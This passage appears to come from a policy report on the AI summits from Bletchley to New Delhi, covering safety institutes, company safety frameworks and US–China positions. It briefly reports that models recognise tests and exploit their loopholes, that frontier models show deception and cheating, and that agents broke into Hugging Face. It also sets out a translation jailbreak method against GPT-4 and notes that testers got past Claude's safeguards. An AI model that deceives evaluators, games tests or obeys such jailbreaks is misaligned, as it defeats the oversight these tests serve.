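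Two days before the summit opened, Biden signed an executive order that legally required American developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4's training, and to share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The voluntary testing started slowly. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let the British institute test a model before release. Anthropic allowed this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, and in August the American institute signed access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Late in 2024 the two institutes published joint pre-release tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known tricks. They could report this to Anthropic but had no power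 to stop the release. The American institute has since examined Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which required no agreement with Beijing because the weights are public.

Tests before release have sometimes changed what companies do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But they also found that such tests had become harder to trust, because models now more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release, even if the institutes had more access.

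### The International AI Safety Report

Sunak also wanted an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate science for the world's governments. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the state of AI science, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

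Bengio's report is modelled on the IPCC, but its writers have full discretion over its content. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard for them to disown. For the AI report, governments nominate members of an advisory panel, who give technical feedback only, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any government's views. It also makes no policy recommendations. This arrangement protects the science from diplomats, but nominating a panel member commits a government to very little.

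The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as catastrophic risks. For 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier, and quoted the Bletchley Declaration in support. They sort these risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as damage to the labour market. They found growing evidence for several of them, including the use of AI by criminals and state-linked groups in real cyberattacks. They judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". He pointed to early signs of deception and cheating in some frontier models, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

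According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the 2026 panel had nominees from 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). China, whose good faith critics had worried about in 2023, was one of the 29. The United States took part in the 2025 edition but declined to back this one, and it is the only signatory of the Bletchley Declaration without a nominee.

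### The critics and the organisers' reply

Before the summit, experts told Computer Weekly (*Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*) that the government was too concerned with speculative catastrophes and not enough with the harm AI was already doing. The organisers replied in the UK government's summary that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on existing ones, and they recorded long discussions of bias, disinformation and elections. Doing both is possible in principle, though the scientific report has since dropped several of those subjects. A narrow agenda did have the advantage that Washington and Beijing could agree on it. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China uses its work on computer vision for surveillance at home, which goes somewhat against the values in agreements it signs. At a summit on civil liberties, that dispute would have come up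 early.

Others thought the companies had too much influence. Stephanie Hare, in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, complained that labour unions, human rights groups and other parts of civil society were missing. The final guest list included some prominent critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade union. Half of the 40 industry bodies on it had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Sunak replied that with public testers, the companies would no longer be the only ones judging their own models. But the testers depended on the companies to grant what he called "privileged access", and the slow start in 2024 showed that the companies could withhold it.

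The organisers hardly disputed the complaint that the summit obliged nobody to act. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticised the lack of steps towards regulation. The chair's summary lists several such steps that participants raised but left for later summits, including putting voluntary promises into law, presuming a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, and beginning tests during training. Cuéllar, whose Carnegie Endowment had advised the British hosts, defended the summit as a beginning. He valued the institutes, the scientific panel and the contacts between ministers who had never met, and hoped the panel would lead to a permanent organisation. The institutes and the report have lasted, which is more than the harshest critics expected, but neither requires a government to restrain anything.

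### The four questions

The answers differ for each of the summit's three agreements.

| | Declaration | Testing before release | Scientific report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed? | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies, none of them Chinese | All the countries at the summit |
| What did they promise? | To study the risks together and act "as appropriate" | To plan for government-backed tests and support them | To support the report and nominate experts |
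| What could anyone check? | Whether they met again | Whether the institutes published results, but not what companies withheld | Whether the report appeared, and who nominated panel members |
| What did they do afterwards? | Met in Seoul in May 2024 | Published the first joint British-American tests in late 2024 | Produced editions in 2025 and 2026, the second without American backing |

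## The Seoul summit of May 2024 and the companies' commitments

South Korea and Britain hosted the follow-up to the Bletchley summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. National leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, attendance fell, and some critics complained that the hosts had diluted the subject by adding innovation and inclusivity. The most specific promises came from companies, including one Chinese developer, but China's government signed nothing.

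### Three texts and China's absence

Ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration on the first day. At Bletchley, the same eleven parties had backed testing before release. The leaders mostly restate shared aims in the text, which is reprinted in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). An annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, contains their plan to link their AI safety institutes in a network.

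On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer statement that described the dangers more specifically than the Bletchley declaration had. They worried about models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and about models that escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies to define when such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The statement did not cover military AI, which was the subject of a separate summit in Seoul in September 2024.

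The third text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from 16 companies.

According to CSIS, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' day, so it could not join the leaders' declaration or the annex. China attended the ministers' session, but Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists it only as a participant, not among the countries that adopted the ministers' statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* confirms the omission. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are also absent from the list of adopting countries, but neither is listed among the main participants.

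It is unclear why China, one of the two countries that matter most, did not sign in Seoul after signing the Bletchley Declaration. The governments' language had become more specific since Bletchley. China may have signed the earlier declaration only because it was vague, though two summits are too few to establish that.

| Text | Who signed? | What did they promise? | What could anyone check? | What did they do afterwards? |
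|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' declaration and annex | Ten countries and the EU, without China | To link their safety institutes | Whether the network met and published tests | Launched the network in November 2024 |
| Ministers' statement | 27 countries and the EU, without China | To work on common thresholds for severe risk | Whether proposals appeared before the Paris summit | Agreed on no common thresholds at Paris |
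| Company commitments | 16 companies, later 20, three of them Chinese | To publish a safety framework and hold back models that are too dangerous | Whether the frameworks appeared, but rarely whether companies followed them | Twelve published one, and at least four of those later weakened their promises to pause |

### What the companies promised

Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

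Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how it will manage severe risks, before the Paris summit. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out what the companies would do:

1. Assess the risks of each frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Outsiders or staff should be able to tell whether a model has crossed one.
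3. Explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or guarding its weights against theft.
4. Continue only if the remaining risk is below the thresholds. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and tests show that its new model can. The company might train the model to refuse such requests and add a filter that blocks them. If testers still got the instructions out, the company could not release the model. If the risk of thieves taking the weights from its data centre was also too high, it would have to stop developing the model.

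In this procedure, the company itself chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether its remedies are good enough. Governments contribute "as appropriate", and companies may keep details secret for commercial reasons. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach, as long as they explained the change in public.

Supporters of the commitments saw some of these weaknesses immediately. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it, as quoted in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The Chinese researcher Zeng Yi wanted the companies' thresholds to be interoperable. The ministers' proposals might have achieved that, but without them each company wrote its own thresholds.

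### Who kept the promise

By the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, ten of the original 16 companies had published a framework of some kind, six of them that month. xAI published a draft, which it promised to revise within three months and finished in August. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung described safety measures for AI that runs on its devices, so METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* puts both in a separate group.

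Four more companies had signed up by 7 February, when the UK Government last updated its official list: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. Magic already had a framework. METR later added Nvidia's to its count, which brought the total to 12 of the 20 companies.

A company may publish a framework that contains very little. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the original 16 companies against every part of the promise and found that ten had fallen short. It gave six companies an F, and none did better than Anthropic's B-, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published a document.

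*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed assessment, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best practices found among its competitors would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall with known methods.

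The thresholds, on which the whole procedure depends, were among the weakest parts. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development. The promises were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had broken them. Seven of the 12 frameworks had no role for internal auditors.

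These scores warrant some caution. Stelling and colleagues judged what companies wrote, without testing whether they acted on it, and concede that low marks may be natural in such a young industry. The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute, which grades the leading developers twice a year, both campaign for stricter oversight. But all three ranked Anthropic first and found serious gaps even there, and anyone can check the finding that several companies published nothing.

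The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examined nine developers and found that five had published a framework by June 2026, when it stopped collecting evidence. Its reviewers graded Anthropic's framework B-, OpenAI's C+, Google DeepMind's C, Meta's C- and xAI's D. Z.ai and Mistral had signed the commitments at Seoul but still had no published framework two years later. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed nor published one. The institute recorded Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented", though for Anthropic it relied on the company's own answers to a survey.

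METR's list of published frameworks includes none from the three Chinese signatories. At Seoul, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had called safety a crucial responsibility. In October 2025 he also signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely, the only head of the nine developers in the index to do so. He may well be sincere, but outsiders could not tell from his signature which results would make Z.ai hold back a model. Unless Z.ai has published a framework since June, they still cannot judge whether withholding the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks was long enough.

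Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The organisers had approached others, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautions against interpreting their absence as a lack of interest. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of safety commitments covering testing and transparency. Chinese companies were apparently more willing to make such commitments at home than at a summit run by Britain and South Korea.

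Parts of the Seoul promise have since become law. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as one. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give regulators a framework. Mistral has signed the code, so regulators may see a framework that the public has not seen. These laws make it riskier for a company to ignore its framework, but a company can reduce that risk by writing a vaguer one.

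### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The company sorted models into safety levels, set out the safeguards each level required, and promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy affected the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when Anthropic turned on stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Adding these safeguards was a much smaller burden on the company than pausing training would have been.

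In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy, version 3.0, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing a plan for improving safety and reporting regularly on the risks of its models. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions, up to 3.4.

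Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and a company that had stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced ahead. The company added that tests were not yet good enough to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to regulate.

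One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers replied that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index describes similar retreats at other companies: OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements based on what competitors do, Google DeepMind in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta weakened its own. More fundamentally, the reviewers objected that a rule that lapses whenever competitors ignore it encourages everyone to lower their standards together. Stelling and colleagues had seen the same danger in frameworks that measure a model's risk relative to what is already on the market.

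Anthropic is probably right that its own pause would not have removed the danger, since several other companies could build a similar model within months. But it already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and a promise to stop is only useful if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt its business. The condition about competitors also had a precedent. Since October 2024, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, and the 2026 version made that exception the normal case.

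Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitments is hard to decide. It no longer promises unconditionally to stop when it cannot make a model safe, which was the most important commitment. But it announced the change and gave reasons, as the signatories had agreed to do, and the clause that lets companies change their approach covers all eight paragraphs, including the one on stopping. If companies may revise that paragraph too, any signatory could drop the strongest promise made at Seoul when it chose.

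Anthropic and OpenAI have both since said that they would support a slowdown or pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms that each can verify. Only governments could arrange such a joint stop, unlike the unilateral stop that a company had earlier promised.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department cited national security and used its powers over exports, which do not depend on the Seoul commitments or any other promise from the developer.

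### The network of safety institutes

The leaders planned a network of AI safety institutes, which were appearing quickly. By the time of the summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had followed Britain and the United States in announcing one, and the EU had suggested that its AI Office could do the same job. The UK Government said the members would share information about models' abilities and risks, track accidents and make their testing methods compatible.

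The United States chaired the network's first meeting, held in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya joined although it had not signed the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy had signed it but took part only through the EU.

In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They asked it questions on academic subjects and in several languages, and checked how often it made things up. They mainly wanted to find out whether different teams could get comparable results from the same tests, which is difficult because small differences in how testers put a question can change a model's score. Later rounds covered more languages and then AI agents, including whether agents would leak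 private data or help with fraud.

This work is modest but would be useful to an agreement between rivals. If the United States and China ever agreed to hold back models above a certain level of ability, they would need tests whose results both accepted, and even friendly governments have found such tests hard to produce.

China has never belonged to the network. The founders agreed to create it at the leaders' session, to which the hosts had not invited China, and in 2024 China had no national safety institute that could have joined. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities and research bodies presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The network has not admitted the association, which is a coalition with no testing centre of its own on the scale of Britain's.

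The British AI Safety Institute and the international network of such institutes both later dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British change was partly one of emphasis, since the institute continued to test models for dangerous abilities and study loss of control.

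The American change matters more for relations with China. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to assess adversaries' AI systems and look for hidden vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in them. So the office best qualified to develop common tests with Chinese scientists must also investigate Chinese models as a threat.

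## The Paris summit of 2025 and the New Delhi summit of 2026

France hosted the third AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi a year later. Far more countries signed the resulting texts than at Bletchley Park or Seoul. But the hosts had shifted their focus from catastrophic risk to investment and access, and each new text contained less about danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same shift, from the existential risks of frontier AI in 2023 to its practical impact in 2026.

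### From safety to action

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and planned it around five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety became part of "trust". More than 1,000 people attended, and President Emmanuel Macron promoted an optimistic view of AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025).

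The largest announcements were about investment. Macron presented plans worth €109 billion, mostly for data centres in France, and promoted the country's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI across the EU.

The release of a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, on 20 January had made such plans look more urgent. The open-weight model matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million, excluding research, staff and earlier experiments. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought.

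Governments without a frontier developer could now hope to build a good model cheaply, which suited the summit's focus on access. Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report, was more worried. He told the Guardian that a competitor with a long lead has time to be careful, but one that thinks its rival has caught up will hurry and may neglect safety.

DeepSeek's release did not cause the change of subject, since France had chosen the summit's name and themes in 2024. EU officials were already asking member states to approve the text on 4 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The release more plausibly affected how Washington and investors saw the race.

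### The Paris statement

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists the signatories' six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without excessive market concentration, good jobs, environmental sustainability and more international coordination. France, India, Kenya and six other countries founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. Other plans included a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs and one observatory to study its energy use.

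The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. The signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there, and promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which mainly means disinformation. They do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and they do not propose the thresholds for severe risk that the Seoul ministers had wanted. A footnote limits the statement to civilian uses of AI.

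The signatories also favour open models, within each country's own rules. That suited Chinese companies, but it sits badly with efforts to control misuse.

China, India, Japan and all 27 members of the EU signed the Paris summit declaration. The list of signatories that Macron's office issued on 11 February names 57 countries, counting Estonia once although it appears twice. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives the number as 60. Russia, the United States and Britain are not on the list. Several international organisations and private bodies, including Hugging Face, also signed.

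### Why Britain and the United States refused

A spokesman for the prime minister said the same day that Britain had not signed because the text did not reflect its positions on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. Five months later Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, repeated the fuller explanation. Britain had agreed with much of the statement but found that it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

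These complaints are fair, since the text barely covers national security. But they would also have applied to the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain wrote and was no clearer about governance. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it would help Britain work with the United States. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, and nothing published so far proves that it was.

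Britain signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Twycross also wrote that the government intended to introduce AI legislation, but its AI update of September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier models.

The American government never explained its refusal, as the Law Gazette noted. Before the summit ended, The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* relayed reports that American officials objected to wording about "sustainable and inclusive AI". Those reports are plausible, because Donald Trump was removing similar language from federal policy at the time. The best official evidence of the government's reasons is the speech his vice president gave that morning.

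### Vance's speech

J. D. Vance began by dismissing safety, the series' original subject. In *Remarks* (Vance, 2025), he said he was there to talk about opportunity, and he treated safety as the theme of an earlier conference. He later said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and that it would depend on building power plants and chip factories.

He gave two main reasons for distrusting safety rules. Regulation could kill a young industry, and the companies that ask for it are often those that already dominate the market. A big company can pay for lawyers and testers that a small one cannot, but a rule can exempt small developers. Joe Biden's reporting order, for instance, had applied only to the largest training runs, which no start-up or graduate student could afford.

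Vance wanted "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI, but he complained about the EU's laws on online content and data protection. Adamson and Madhani (2025) saw the speech as a sign of a widening rift between American deregulation, European rules and China's state-backed expansion.

Vance's remarks about authoritarian governments matter most for cooperation with China. Without naming China, he accused such governments of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He promised to keep dangerous capabilities from America's adversaries and warned other countries that working with such governments "never pays off in the long-term". Chinese vice premier Zhang Guoqing attended the summit as Xi Jinping's special representative. Near the end of the speech, Vance conceded that some safety concerns remained, but the danger he described at length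 came from rivals, and on that view the obvious way to be safer is to stay ahead of them.

### China's safety association

China used the summit to present the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a think tank under the industry ministry. Its supporters include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network and puts "development" before "safety".

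Fu explained the choice on a panel with Bengio shortly before the summit. She said there were already many institutes and that "network" emphasised collaboration. She regretted that relations between the United States and China were getting worse while the science was advancing. She also defended open models, arguing that more people can examine them and find their flaws. Bengio agreed that openness makes problems easier to study but pointed out that it also helps criminals.

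It was initially unclear how much the association could do. In June 2025, Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest found in a study for the Carnegie Endowment that it mainly represented China in international discussions and had few functions at home. This would make it a useful contact for foreign researchers, but it could not order a Chinese developer to submit a model for testing.

Some of its members can do the technical work themselves. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks, with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological misuse and deception. Several models crossed a yellow line, but none crossed a red one. The researchers set the lines and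 ran the tests themselves, as American companies do. Their categories are close to those that Western testers use, so American and Chinese scientists would have results to compare if their governments let them.

The association appeared at an unfortunate time, just as the new American government was losing interest in safety and Britain was about to drop "safety" from its institute's name.

### The critics and the French reply

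Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both called Paris a missed opportunity. Bengio said the science pointed to major risks, and that leaders should take them much more seriously because they were close. Amodei thought that AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027, and wanted the next summit to treat the subject with more urgency. But his first demand was that democracies stay ahead of authoritarian countries, partly by controlling the supply of chips, and he did not ask for a deal with Beijing.

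France replied that catastrophe was only one of AI's problems. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, defended an agenda that covered jobs, energy and the power of a few large companies. Unlike Vance, Macron supported regulation. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said. France had also launched an AI evaluation institute, INESIA, ten days before the summit, though it coordinates existing agencies and has few resources of its own.

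In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move from Bletchley's emphasis on safety to a broader agenda, but were disappointed by what the governments did with it.

The French were right that an AI summit need not be only about disasters, but they could have added new subjects without dropping that one. Ministers in Seoul had discussed innovation and access and still described how a model might help build a biological weapon. Nobody in Paris took over the work on severe-risk thresholds, and the summit's statement gave no reason for leaving it out.

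### New Delhi: who endorsed the declaration

India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country. In NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute said it would be good for the world if people stopped seeing AI as merely a race between the United States and China. He said India was rejecting that view more confidently than any other country.

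This time the United States and China both endorsed the declaration. The Indian Ministry of External Affairs' official list (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. News reports give different figures because the total rose over time. It was 88 on 21 February and 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

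Britain is also on the list, as is Russia, which had signed none of the earlier declarations. Russia and Ukraine endorsed the text while at war with each other, and Iran and Israel both endorsed it after fighting in June 2025. Governments this hostile to one another can endorse the same text only if it requires very little of them.

The declaration has seven themes, most of them about spreading the benefits of AI, such as access to computing resources, economic growth, science and skills. For each theme, the endorsers "recognize" or "take note of" a new platform or set of principles, and the declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

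The paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI" is the closest the declaration comes to a safety section. In it, the governments say it is important to understand AI's "potential security aspects". They support "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow innovation, and they recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices that any country can use. The words "safety", "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the declaration. The governments also did not mention the second International AI Safety Report, which had come out earlier that month.

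The New Delhi text contains nothing on global governance and only vague phrases about security, so Britain, by its own standards, should have found it worse than the text it rejected in Paris. Britain may have changed its mind about the value of refusing, or it may have found it easier to sign once the United States had decided to. It is hard to tell from outside which explanation is right.

### What the companies promised

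The Indian government also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that joined, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. It lists no Chinese company.

They made two promises:

1. They will publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* says the data should help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity.
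2. They will strengthen tests of how well models work in different languages and local contexts.

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes these as safety commitments, which overstates them. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies of usage before the summit, so the first promise required little new from them. Neither promise requires a company to withhold a model, unlike the strongest one made at Seoul.

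The promise about languages may do more for safety than it appears to. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University took 520 harmful requests that GPT-4 almost always refused in English and translated them into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages for each request, they got harmful answers 79 per cent of the time. OpenAI has improved its models since, but a company that tests its safeguards only in English could miss similar failures. The safety benefit depends on companies testing whether models refuse dangerous requests in other languages, as well as whether they answer ordinary questions correctly.

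### The American position in New Delhi

The American delegation made clear that its signature did not mean support for international rules. Its leader, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, said "We totally reject global governance of AI". He thought that "bureaucracies and centralised control" would hold back AI's adoption, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) presented this position as a continuation of Vance's attempt to move the conversation from safety to opportunity.

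Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that he called regulatory and other frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national one. His objection was to rules made above the national level. Because the New Delhi text does not contain the word "governance", he could reject global governance on the same day that Washington's endorsement of the text was pending. The Paris statement had supported a UN dialogue and scientific panel on governance.

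Kratsios offered other countries American technology instead. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls this "real AI sovereignty", meaning that each country would run AI for its own purposes on systems bought from the United States. A buyer would still depend on American suppliers and on export licences, which the US government can refuse. But a country with no frontier developer would otherwise have to depend on China or accept weaker systems.

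During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that tries to secure supplies of chips and minerals and rely less on China for them. Fortune lists Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel among its earlier members, and interprets India's entry as a sign of warmer relations with Washington. In the same week, the United States endorsed a vague text that China also endorsed, and signed a more practical one with India that was partly directed against China.

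The money was also more substantial. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed infrastructure pledges of more than $250 billion, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, announced plans worth about $210 billion that week. These are intentions spread over many years, so it is too early to know how much anyone will build.

### Wider agreement or emptier agreement

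The change shows most clearly in the governments' wording. At Bletchley they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Paris they promised to address "the risks of AI to information integrity", and in New Delhi they said it was important to understand "potential security aspects". The number of countries rose from 28 to 57 and then to 90.

The hosts' priorities and the change of government in Washington explain the weakness of the New Delhi text more than the larger number of signatories does. A text for 90 countries usually has to be vaguer than one for 28, but 26 of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley also endorsed the New Delhi text, all except Nigeria and Turkey. They could have published a stronger statement of their own alongside it, and did not. France had already broadened the agenda while Biden was president, so Trump's election cannot be the whole reason. Once he was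 in office, however, the United States would probably not have signed a strong text on catastrophic risk.

Wider participation still has some value. Any serious limit on AI would have to cover data centres in places such as India and the Gulf, or companies could move their work there. Governments that learn to test models now would also be better prepared to help enforce such a limit. They could learn from the Trusted AI Commons if the larger countries put useful tests in it.

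The Bletchley Declaration is still the only text of the series in which the United States and China both acknowledged that AI could cause a catastrophe. The later summits dropped that acknowledgement, but they did not abandon any binding duty, because Bletchley had required no specific action either. Samm Sacks hoped for just such an acknowledgement from Trump and Xi. By that modest standard, New Delhi was a step backwards, although both countries signed its text.

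| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed? | 57 countries on the first list, including China but not the United States or Britain | 90 countries, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia; at least 11 developers made separate pledges |
| What did they promise? | To widen access to AI and continue talks on governance | To cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and science; companies would publish usage data and test in more languages |
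| What could anyone check? | Whether the platform and observatories appeared | Whether the shared tools and company data appeared, but not what companies left out |
| What did they do afterwards? | 50 of the 57 endorsed the New Delhi text, which says less about safety | The United States and China took up AI risk in direct talks, outside the summits |

Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, confirmed in New Delhi that his country will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Switzerland is neutral, and Geneva is home to the International Telecommunication Union and many other international bodies. Switzerland has endorsed all three of the texts compared here, so its record does not show whether it will bring catastrophic risk back onto the agenda. It will also have to decide how much of a text it is willing to cut to get the United States to sign.

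## The United Nations, the military AI summits and China's proposed world organisation

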